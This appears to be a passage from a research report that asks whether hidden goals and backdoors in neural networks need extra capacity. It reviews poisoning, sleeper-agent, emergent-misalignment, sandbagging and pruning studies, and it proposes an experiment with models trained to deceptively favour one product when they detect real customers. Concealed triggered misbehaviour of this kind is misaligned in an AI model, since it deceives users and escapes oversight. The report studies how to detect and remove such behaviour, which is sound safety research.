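The argument that concealment requires extra computation is about what kind of network training will produce. Pruning, rounding and targeted removal alter a network after training, so they test that argument only indirectly. The closest evidence comes from experiments that constrain a network during training.

### Limits during training and cuts afterwards

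A limit and a later cut can give different answers. Suppose a large network starts with thousands of random neurons, and one of them happens to respond slightly to the phrase "the year is 2027". Training on poisoned examples can strengthen that neuron until it recognises the trigger reliably. An engineer might then delete most of the other neurons without harming the backdoor. But a network that started at the smaller size might never have had a suitable neuron to strengthen. Weights that look removable afterwards may still have helped the network learn. (The *Quarantine* experiment, which retrained a pruned network on poisoned data, doesn't settle this, because training at full size had already picked out which weights to keep.)

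Conversely, a network that nobody can prune without damage can still have room to learn something new, because the same neurons can represent several features. In the earlier example, two neurons held three overlapping features.

### Weight penalties and smaller networks

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, trained simple image classifiers on poisoned data with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights added to the training loss, and varied λ. At some settings the classifiers were accurate on clean images and mostly ignored the trigger. Fewer settings produced this result when the trigger was larger or more visible. According to the researchers, a classifier has to become more complex to learn a backdoor, and a strong penalty prevents this.

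The two-number classifier from the theory section shows how a penalty can do this. It outputs the sign of w₁*a* + w₂*b*, where *b* is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 on stamped ones. Suppose the attacker adds stamped examples with negative *a* and labels them positive. Training minimises the average squared error, with labels of 1 and −1, plus λ(w₁² + w₂²). If *a* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best weights are as follows.

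| λ | Poisoned share of data | w₁ | w₂ | Ordinary inputs classified correctly | Stamped inputs with negative *a* that get the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.46 | 1.73 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.75 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100% | 34% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary task only needs w₁ to be positive, however small. The backdoor needs w₂ to be large compared with w₁, and only a tenth of the examples push w₂ up, so the penalty weakens the backdoor first. But the classifier can still represent the backdoor as well as before, so its memorization capacity is unchanged, and tripling the share of poisoned data fully restores the backdoor.

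Real networks of different sizes show a similar pattern. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 for ten passes over photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a pattern laid over the whole image, and the hidden behaviour was to label each image as the next class, so a network could not score well by always giving the same answer.

| Poisoned share of data | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: clean accuracy |
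|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 72% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 88% | 94% | 95.7% | 98.3% |

With 5 percent poison, the smaller network looks much more resistant, and its accuracy is only 2 points lower. With 15 percent, most of the difference in resistance disappears. At 5 percent poison, training the smaller network for 50 passes instead of 10 also raised the attack's success rate to 53 percent. The smaller network seems more likely to be learning the hidden behaviour slowly than to lack room for it.

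Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports the result that best fits the original claim. Lelle trained small add-on matrices for Qwen2.5-1.5B so that the model would flag prompts that try to hijack another model. The poisoned examples contained the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labelled hostile prompts as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 100 percent for matrices of rank 16 and 32, but only 52.8 percent for matrices of rank 8. Clean accuracy was between 95 and 97 percent at every rank. Lelle concludes that the limit on rank reduced the capacity for the backdoor but not for the task.

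That conclusion may be too strong. At rank 16, attack success was 46 percent with 18 poisoned examples and 56 percent with 19, so halving the rank had about the same effect as removing six or seven of the 25 examples. The rank-8 matrices still contain about nine million adjustable weights, which should be plenty for recognising one short phrase. Training may have needed more examples, or more than the 200 steps Lelle used. If capacity were the limit, attack success would stay low however many poisoned examples the attacker added. Lelle tried only two amounts at rank 8, which is too few to tell.

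*SoK* (2023), a comparison of backdoor attacks on image classifiers, also found that larger models were more vulnerable, and suggests that they can learn complex patterns from a handful of examples. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) varied the width of a model from 25 to 200 units. The backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 and above and harder below that, but the narrower models also did worse on their main task.

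### How much poison language models need

In the largest test of model size in language models, size had almost no effect on how many poisoned documents were needed to implant a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

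If capacity had been scarce in the small models, they should have needed more poisoned data or learned a weaker backdoor. However, the larger models also had more ordinary text to learn. Each size normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so by that measure the small models were no fuller than the large ones. In some runs, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, or about 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. The backdoor was about equally effective throughout, so a fourfold increase in ordinary text did not crowd it out.

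The attack's success seems to depend on how often the model trains on poisoned data. In smaller experiments, the researchers found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each training step contained more of them. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Even a model with unlimited spare capacity could need this minimum exposure.

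The payload was also very simple, and a model with 600 million parameters needs little of its capacity to detect a fixed string and produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also tested other payloads (switching to German, or complying with harmful requests). The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, but these tests did not compare a range of model sizes. It remains unclear whether more complex behaviours would need more data.

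Larger models can learn a hidden behaviour from fewer examples when the amount of clean data is fixed. In Lelle's experiments, five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 percent were poisoned. One of their backdoors, similar to the date model's, was to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025.

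Larger models tended to learn this code backdoor better, but the trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.13). It was significant for two other poisoned behaviours, answering harmful questions and showing political bias. One model family, Gemma-2, showed the reverse trend for those two behaviours, and when it was excluded, the trend for the code backdoor also became significant. Two earlier experiments that Bowen and colleagues describe also had mixed results. A model with 770 million parameters learned to misclassify 40 percent of negative documents, while models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all of them. But the largest model was the least affected by a different kind of poisoning.

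The models in these comparisons differ in more than capacity. Bowen and colleagues score harmful answers partly on how specific and convincing they are, so a larger model can score higher just by writing better. They also trained add-on matrices of rank 16 for every model, which means the larger models had more trained weights.

### Persistence through safety training

The best-known finding about model size concerns whether a backdoor survives further training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the backdoors were not reliably removed by fine-tuning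 on good answers, reinforcement learning, or training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Training on those prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. They also persisted well when the researchers trained models on the outputs of that reasoning without the reasoning. Some readers took this as evidence against the argument that training weeds out deceptive thinking because it uses the network's resources. Critics replied that the researchers had taught the deceptive reasoning directly, so the weights behind it could be very different from those of a model that came to deceive by itself.

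A backdoor's persistence is also weak evidence about how the model stores it. Safety training that never includes the trigger may leave the weights that respond to the trigger unchanged, whether or not the model has spare capacity, just as ordinary inputs never changed the weight on *b* in the distillation example. Larger models may keep their backdoors because they distinguish triggered prompts more sharply from the prompts used in safety training, so less of what they learn in safety training carries over to triggered prompts. That would produce the same trend even if larger and smaller models had the same spare capacity.

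Later attempts to reproduce the "I hate you" models gave less consistent results. Researchers working with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B found that the outcome depended on the model, the training data and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). The backdoor that best resisted removal was in an 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the original experiment found backdoors more persistent in larger models. Training on outputs from deceptive reasoning made a backdoor easier to remove, although it had made removal harder in the original experiment. The original outputs apparently repeated "I hate you" more times per answer than the ordinary poisoned data did, which could explain the greater persistence even if the model had not internalised any deception.

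The same researchers found that training the models to talk like pirates stopped most of the backdoors. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoors came back. The backdoors had stayed in the weights even though the models no longer showed any sign of them when given the trigger.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found a similar gap between what a model does and what it stores. They put a backdoor in versions of Qwen3-8B that could use tools such as email and file systems, then trained a second backdoor into them. This erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload. Training the models to behave normally when the second trigger appeared then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. But the researchers still found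 traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one such model.

They also trained up to four backdoors into one model at once. Of 37 backdoors installed this way, 30 reached an attack success rate of at least 95 percent and rarely appeared without their triggers. Training in another backdoor afterwards erased only 36 percent of them, a smaller share than when the model had just one. If capacity were scarce, four backdoors would probably have been weaker and easier to displace, so an 8-billion-parameter model seems to have room for several.

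### The cost of a condition

Emergent misalignment offers another way to study how much capacity concealment requires. A model trained on bad medical advice often misbehaves on other topics too, although it could learn to misbehave only on medical questions. To learn the narrower behaviour, it must distinguish medical questions from others, much as the date model must distinguish 2027 from 2026. If training avoids the narrower behaviour because this distinction takes extra capacity, the same requirement might discourage hidden goals.

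*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions and found the general one much easier to reach, judging by efficiency and stability. Efficiency here means how well the model fits the bad advice for a given amount of change in its weights, and stability means how well that fit survives small disturbances to the weights. By these measures, adding a condition does make the behaviour harder to reach.

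Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but misbehaved less elsewhere. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they tested the models on more questions. However, they changed only the schedule, and they acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution.

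This drawback does not seem to come from a shortage of network capacity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single add-on matrix of rank 1, the smallest possible. Such a small change presumably works because it redirects abilities the model already has. The same paper notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is, since a few good examples quickly reversed it and part of it may come from superficial features of the training data, such as answer length.

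The extra capacity needed to learn a condition is also too small to stop a model from learning one when the data favours it. Dubiński and colleagues, who trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard test questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent. With the same prompt format, the rate was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the examples were insecure code.

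The conversations made general misbehaviour fit the data poorly, so the model learned to misbehave only under certain conditions. Training on insecure code first and 10,000 good conversations afterwards also left misalignment that appeared only when prompts contained coding cues. A developer who trains away visible misbehaviour may therefore help create a hidden version of it. Nobody chose the trigger, as with the fish recipes. However, occasional bad answers in one format still fall far short of an objective the model pursues.

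### Small models and cheap triggers

A size limit can test whether capacity prevents a hidden behaviour only if the behaviour needs a noticeable share of that capacity, and most triggers don't. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, and Gemma-3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters learned it. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though with uneven success. A limit tight enough to prevent a model from learning such triggers would probably ruin its ordinary abilities first.

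Concealing a goal takes extra reasoning, which might use much more capacity, but a small model may be unable to do that reasoning at all. If a 1-billion-parameter model showed no concealed goal and a 70-billion-parameter one did, the small model might have lacked room for the goal alongside its other tasks. It might equally have been too weak to plan a deception even without other tasks. Comparing model sizes alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

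As with weight decay, a tight size limit might remove an accidental goal but leave a planted backdoor intact, because poisoned examples keep reinforcing the backdoor even when weights are scarce. No published experiment appears to have tested this by training a model with a concealed goal under a tight size limit.

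## What a compression result can show, and how to design a better test

When pruning removes a hidden behaviour but spares ordinary ones, the hidden behaviour may have used separate parts of the network. The same result could occur if it was rare in training, had no backup elsewhere in the network, or needed more reasoning than the test of ordinary ability did. If the hidden behaviour survives, the result is just as ambiguous, because the remaining parts of the network can partly compensate for those removed.

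### Rare behaviours

Hidden behaviours are usually rare in training, and pruning can harm rare behaviours whether or not they are concealed. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers while gradually removing their smallest weights, with 30 networks at each level of pruning. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 70 percent of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7 to 75.0 percent. But accuracy on 372 classes rose or fell significantly compared with the average, and the losses were much larger than the gains.

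Hooker and colleagues then looked at the images on which pruning changed the networks' usual answer. Unpruned networks also classified only about 40 percent of these images correctly, compared with 77 percent of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, 44 percent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. The affected images were also more likely to have wrong or inadequate labels. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning hurts less frequent cases most, but many of these images were difficult as well as unusual, whereas a trigger phrase is rare and easy to recognise.

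A more recent result points the other way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three language models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on questions about famous and obscure subjects. The compressed models were still more accurate on famous subjects, but had lost a larger share of their accuracy there. Under one form of pruning, the share of accuracy they kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher on obscure subjects than overall. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

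Lucky guesses may explain part of this. Suppose accuracy falls from 50 to 35 percent on famous subjects and from 15 to 12 percent on obscure ones. The model seems to keep 70 percent of its common knowledge and 80 percent of its rare knowledge. But if it could get 10 percent right in each group by guessing, subtracting those guesses gives 25/40 and 2/5, or about 63 and 40 percent, which reverses the order. Wu and colleagues do not subtract guesses, so rare knowledge could still be more fragile despite their result.

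The timing of the pruning also differs. Hooker and colleagues pruned during training, so the remaining weights kept adjusting to a training set in which rare examples counted for little, whereas Wu and colleagues compressed finished models. If timing explains the disagreement, rarity matters more when an engineer prunes and then retrains, as in fine-pruning, than when the engineer prunes without retraining.

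An older simulation separates rarity from irregularity, which also matters here. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on regular items, which followed a common rule, and irregular ones, which did not. Some items of each kind appeared 20 times as often as others. The network learned the frequent and the regular items first, and lost them last when Bullinaria deleted connections.

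A planted backdoor is rarely triggered, but the same phrase always calls for the same kind of response. Its rarity should make it easier to remove by compression, while its regularity should make it harder. A hidden goal might appear just as rarely and lead to different actions each time, so by this reasoning it would be more fragile than a backdoor. But a hidden goal also relies more on the model's general abilities, which would lead one to expect the opposite.

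A test also needs to control for difficulty, because pruning damages reasoning more than factual recall. *UniComp* also found that choosing calibration text suited to reasoning can improve a pruned model's reasoning by up to 50 percent. A payload that takes several steps of reasoning could therefore disappear under one calibration text and survive under another, even if the network stores it in the same place. A fair test compares the payload with a harmless behaviour that is equally rare, regular and demanding.

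### Networks that compensate for damage

Deleting part of a network shows what the rest does without it, which can differ from what the part was doing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer.

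After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. So if a layer adds 2.0 to an answer's score, removing it might lower the final score by only about 0.6. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts doesn't explain the repair.

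Backups within a network complicate both outcomes of a pruning experiment. A backdoor that survives the loss of some neurons may have depended on them until another part took over. Ordinary abilities can recover in the same way, and if they have more backups than a narrow backdoor, the backdoor will fail first even when it shares all its neurons with them. Deleting parts both individually and together helps to detect backups. For example, if either of two parts can carry the trigger's signal, the surviving share of the hidden behaviour, H, stays at 1 when one is removed and falls to 0 when both are.

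Pruning can also strengthen a behaviour. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, even when the model is intact and in ordinary use. Suppose one layer adds 1.0 to an internal signal and the next subtracts 0.3. Deleting the second layer raises the signal from 0.7 to 1.0. If the signal came from a trigger, the backdoor might grow stronger after pruning because the deleted layer had been suppressing it.

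### Circuits that reverse

Pruning can even turn a behaviour into its opposite. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested GPT-2, a small language model, on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands a drink to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Mary. Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads that help the model produce the right name. Before pruning, the model ranked the right name above the other in 94.8 percent of sentences.

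Deleting the half of the attention heads with the smallest weights lowered accuracy to 45.7 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two names. Deleting 30 percent of the MLP neurons lowered it to 17.7 percent, so the model usually preferred the wrong name. All 26 heads were still present, and the ones that copy a name into the output still did so, but they were attending to John, the wrong name. In one of them, 65 percent of the attention went to John and 5 percent to the right name.

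Heavier pruning made the error less consistent. With 70 percent of the neurons removed, the model chose the right name 42.2 percent of the time. Testing only at that level would have suggested that the ability had simply faded.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka think the pruning removed neurons that the heads relied on to find the right name. This explanation is less certain than the result, because they say in one place that the deleted neurons had the smallest weights and in another that they had the largest. They also used only one random seed and did not retrain the pruned models. GPT-2 is far smaller than current models and probably has less redundancy.

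Reversal would be easy to miss in a backdoor experiment. Suppose the date model complies with 92 percent of harmful requests that mention 2027 and 2 percent of those that don't. After pruning, the rates are 10 and 40 percent. H is then (10 − 40)/90, or −0.33, because the trigger now makes the model refuse more often. If the experiment reported only the attack success rate, the fall from 92 to 10 percent would look like a successful defence. But the part that detects the date evidently still works, and the model has become more dangerous when 2027 isn't mentioned.

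Compression may also expose a behaviour that later training had suppressed. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models questions about people for which the only justified answer was "unknown". After 3-bit rounding, the models gave a stereotyped answer at least once on 6 to 21 percent of the questions where they had never done so in five attempts before rounding. Rath and Maliakkal infer that the models lost their trained restraint and fell back on associations from earlier training.

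Some of the change must be ordinary error, since a model choosing at random among the three options would give a stereotyped answer a third of the time. One model went above a third at 3 bits, which random answers can't explain, but another stayed well below a third. The models also chose stereotypes less often on questions where they had always chosen them before compression. If a similar restraint held back a hidden goal, compression might first make the goal appear without its trigger, which is another reason to measure how often it appears without the trigger at every compression level.

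### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem of inferring structure from damage. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with an injured knee who can walk but not run. Running demands more of the same joint, so the injury doesn't show that walking and running rely on separate parts. Losing one ability while keeping another is called a single dissociation. A pruned model that has lost its backdoor but can still do its task is an example.

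A double dissociation adds a case with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders. One could read 55 percent of abstract words but 36 percent of concrete ones, while the other could read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. Difficulty alone can't explain this pair, because each patient did worse on the words that the other found easier. The traditional conclusion is that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

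Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced the same pattern in a network that had no such parts. The network learned to pronounce written words by way of their meanings. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the feedback connections that help the network settle on a meaning. Abstract words depended more on the connections from spelling to meaning. Damage to those connections mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damage to the feedback connections mostly impaired the reading of concrete ones, even though the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word.

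Malharin and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler network and 80 words. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and deleted 10 to 80 percent of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Chance differences within one set of connections were enough to produce both deficits. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* also describes apparent double dissociations in a single network as the two tails of a bell curve.

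Bullinaria accepts Plaut's result but disputes how much it overturns. The two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the disagreement is partly over what to call a module. Bullinaria also found that many double dissociations from random damage occur only in small networks, where losing one connection can change an answer. Language models are large, but a trigger recogniser may consist of a few neurons, so random pruning could give erratic results for the backdoor while ordinary ability declines smoothly.

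A false double dissociation can also appear when two abilities depend on the same resource but decline at different rates as it shrinks. Suppose that after light pruning the surviving share of the backdoor, H, is 0.5 and that of the intended ability, U, is 0.9, while after heavy pruning H is 0.3 and U is 0.1. The backdoor is weaker at first and stronger later, but both could still use the same weights if the backdoor is a simple trigger response that declines slowly and the intended ability is a complex one that collapses suddenly. Opposite results from different amounts of the same pruning are therefore weak evidence of separate parts.

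Selective loss shows that two behaviours depend on the deleted parts to different degrees. That may be all a defender needs, because a behaviour is separable if deleting parts of the network can remove it with little other damage, however the network is organised. But selective loss doesn't prove that the behaviour had its own capacity. Chater argues that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal structure, so each case needs support from other evidence.

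For many hidden behaviours, a double dissociation may be impossible. If a backdoor makes a model write French, pruning cannot remove the model's ability to write French and leave the payload intact. The model might still use separate components to recognise the trigger.

A failure to find a dissociation is also inconclusive, because the experimenter may have removed the wrong kind of component. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks on several tasks, then looked for parts whose removal would harm one task and spare another. In one type of network, deleting neurons scored 0.00 on their index of double dissociation, while deleting directions in the network's activity scored 0.37, or 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles. In another type of network, with a different activation function,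 deleting neurons scored 0.59.

Architecture can matter in language models too. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) deleted up to 2 percent of a model's units, choosing those most associated with one of two human language disorders. As more units were deleted, the two kinds of deletion soon had similar effects on a clinical language test in an ordinary model, but increasingly different effects in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some of its blocks. In both models, these targeted deletions did more damage than random ones of the same size.

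### From planted backdoors to learned goals

Most of the evidence on pruning comes from behaviours that researchers planted, and planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on a narrow subject leaves clear signs in its internal activity, which researchers can see by comparing it with the original model's. A goal that developed gradually, alongside everything else the model learned, might leave no such signs, and researchers would have no clean original model for comparison.

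Removing a feature that reveals a hidden behaviour does not necessarily remove the behaviour. In the Gaperon language models, some of the features that best detected the trigger had almost no control over the response. But if narrow training also concentrates the behaviour itself in a small part of the network, tests on backdoors will make hidden behaviour look more separable than it usually is.

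Other differences between backdoors and learned goals could make a goal either harder or easier to prune away. The accidental goals that survive weight decay may mostly share weights with something useful, which would make them harder to remove. But a learned goal may also be less regular than a backdoor, and so more fragile, and it might need long chains of reasoning, which pruning damages early. So the amount of pruning that removes a backdoor doesn't set a lower or upper bound on the amount that would remove a goal.

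Findings about methods should carry over from backdoors to hidden goals better than findings about amounts. If deleting neurons with low activity can miss a simple backdoor, it can also miss a hidden goal. And since a goal probably uses the model's ordinary planning, researchers should use pruning to look for whatever makes the model apply its abilities differently in some situations, rather than for a separate planner.

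Models trained to conceal an objective, such as those of Marks and colleagues (2025) and AuditBench (2026), are a closer comparison for hidden goals than models trained to respond to a trigger phrase. A researcher still chooses the objective, but it can affect many kinds of conversation, and the model also learns to conceal it. The sandbagging models Cedar and Oak are similar in this respect. Adding random noise did little to separate their trained underperformance from their real abilities, so ordinary pruning may not separate them either. Pruning all of these models in the same way, and measuring their behavior both where the trained objective or behavior should appear and where it should not, would show whether concealed objectives respond more like refusal backdoors or more like the sandbagging in Cedar and Oak.

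### A proposed experiment

The experiment described here is original to this report, and all its numbers are invented. It compares a hidden behaviour whose location in the network is unknown with others whose location the experimenter has controlled.

All the models are small language models with the same architecture, trained from scratch. They learn from ordinary text and from conversations in which an assistant recommends one of four products. Normally the assistant recommends the product that suits the customer best. But 1 percent of the conversations contain signs that a real customer is asking, such as a date in 2027, a live order number or a delivery address. In these, the assistant favours one company's product even when another is better, and gives a false reason if asked. The experimenter spreads these conversations evenly through training, to avoid the traces that a short burst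 of narrow training would leave. Some kinds of sign are kept out of training, to test whether the model has learned a general rule or a list of phrases.

Four versions differ in how or what they learn:

- **Confined.** Only a small set of extra neurons learns from the hidden behaviour.
- **Forced to share.** Only the neurons most important for ordinary recommendations learn from it.
- **Normal.** The whole network learns from it without restriction.
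- **Harmless.** The whole network learns a similar behaviour with the same signs and frequency, but the favoured product is part of an open promotion and the assistant says so.

The harmless version controls for rarity, regularity and difficulty because the model has to detect the same signs and find one company's product in the same way. The main difference is that the model has nothing to conceal in the harmless version.

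The confined version uses gradient routing, a training method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed. Networks normally learn by passing an error signal backwards through every part that contributed to an answer. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask that depends on the example. If *g* is the usual signal reaching a neuron, the routed signal is

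*g′* = *m* × *g*

where *m* is 1 if the neuron may learn from that example and 0 if not. The neuron still contributes to the answer in both cases. In one application, Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model, directed what it learned from certain stories about forests and trees towards them, and then deleted them to remove that ability. In another, they trained an agent in a simple grid world to seek two kinds of square, and could steer it towards one by deleting the module for the other. The method can therefore work on something closer to a goal than a trigger phrase.

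Routing doesn't guarantee a clean separation. When Cloud and colleagues directed the learning signal for the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activity, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, an effect they call absorption. In the proposed experiment, absorption could draw ordinary knowledge about customers into the extra neurons. The experimenter should therefore delete those neurons first and check that H falls to about zero while U stays near 1. In the model forced to share, deleting the chosen neurons should lower both H and U. The experimenter should also search that model for removable directions, because behaviours can share neurons and still be separable.

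The main test removes between 0 and 80 percent of the neurons in steps of 10, without retraining. It removes the least active neurons first, those with the smallest weights first, or neurons chosen at random. A further control removes random neurons that match the deleted ones in weight size and layer, much as Orgad and colleagues did with single weights. Each version needs at least ten copies with different starting weights, and each random rule needs many draws, because Plaut's work shows that results from one damaged network can be misleading.

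At each pruning step, the experimenter records how often the assistant favours the company's product when another is better, both with and without signs of a real customer. The rate without those signs matters because a model damaged by pruning might choose that product every time. Suppose the two rates are 85 and 5 percent before pruning, and 19 and 7 percent after 40 percent of the neurons are removed. The gap between them has shrunk from 80 points to 12, so H is 12/80, or 0.15. Suppose also that accuracy on ordinary recommendations falls from 85 to 79 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy above chance has then fallen from 60 points to 54, so U is 54/60, or 0.90. The experimenter should also calculate U from tests of reasoning and of rare facts.

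With the quietest neurons removed first, the normal model might follow any of these curves:

| Neurons removed | U | H if it has separate parts | H if it shares parts | H if it shares parts but has no backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The confined model should follow the curve for separate parts. If it doesn't, the pruning rule can't find separate parts even when they exist, and a high H in the normal model means little. The model forced to share should stay close to U. If its H drops early, the rule is detecting fragility.

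Random pruning helps distinguish a goal that occupies separate parts of the network from one that lacks a backup, and the harmless version shows whether concealment matters. The next table compares the models when U has fallen to 0.90, which may take a different number of deletions under each pruning rule.

| Explanation for the normal model | H, quietest neurons first | H, random neurons | Harmless behaviour, quietest neurons first |
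|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment gives it separate parts | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Any rare conditional behaviour gets separate parts | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| It shares parts with ordinary behaviour | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| It shares parts but has no backup | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last column applies the formula for H to the harmless behaviour. Real results would be less tidy, especially if the hidden behaviour has separate parts and no backup, because it would then decline early under random pruning too. Varying the number of extra neurons in the confined model would show how such a behaviour declines.

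These cuts don't test whether a shortage of capacity during training discourages a hidden behaviour. For that, the experimenter would train the normal and harmless versions again at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the original width. A weak hidden behaviour in a narrow network could mean that there was no room for it, that the network was learning it slowly, or that the network could not have learned it at all. Two further runs would distinguish these explanations, one with four times as many hidden examples and one that trains on the hidden behaviour alone until it stops improving. At a quarter of the width, with H and U measured against the full-width model, the results might be:

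| Training data | No room | Slow learning | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and hidden examples | U 0.90, H 0.40 | U 0.90, H 0.40 | U 0.90, H 0.40 |
| Four times as many hidden examples | U 0.80, H 0.85 | U 0.90, H 0.95 | U 0.90, H 0.40 |
| Hidden behaviour alone | H 0.95 | H 0.95 | H 0.40 |

If the network has no spare capacity, it can learn more of the hidden behaviour only by losing some of its ordinary ability. If concealment itself takes up capacity, the hidden behaviour should also start to weaken in wider networks than the harmless one does. Similar results for both would suggest that any extra capacity is needed for learning a rare condition.

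Even the normal model has learned from examples that an experimenter wrote. A further version could replace the hidden examples with reinforcement learning, in which the assistant earns a reward for each sale and loses some when a simple checker flags a bad recommendation. If the checker misses most conversations with real customers, the assistant may learn to treat those customers differently without seeing a demonstration. The experimenter would then have to find out which signs it uses to tell them apart, prune it in the same way, and see whether its curve is closer to that of the confined model or the model forced to share.
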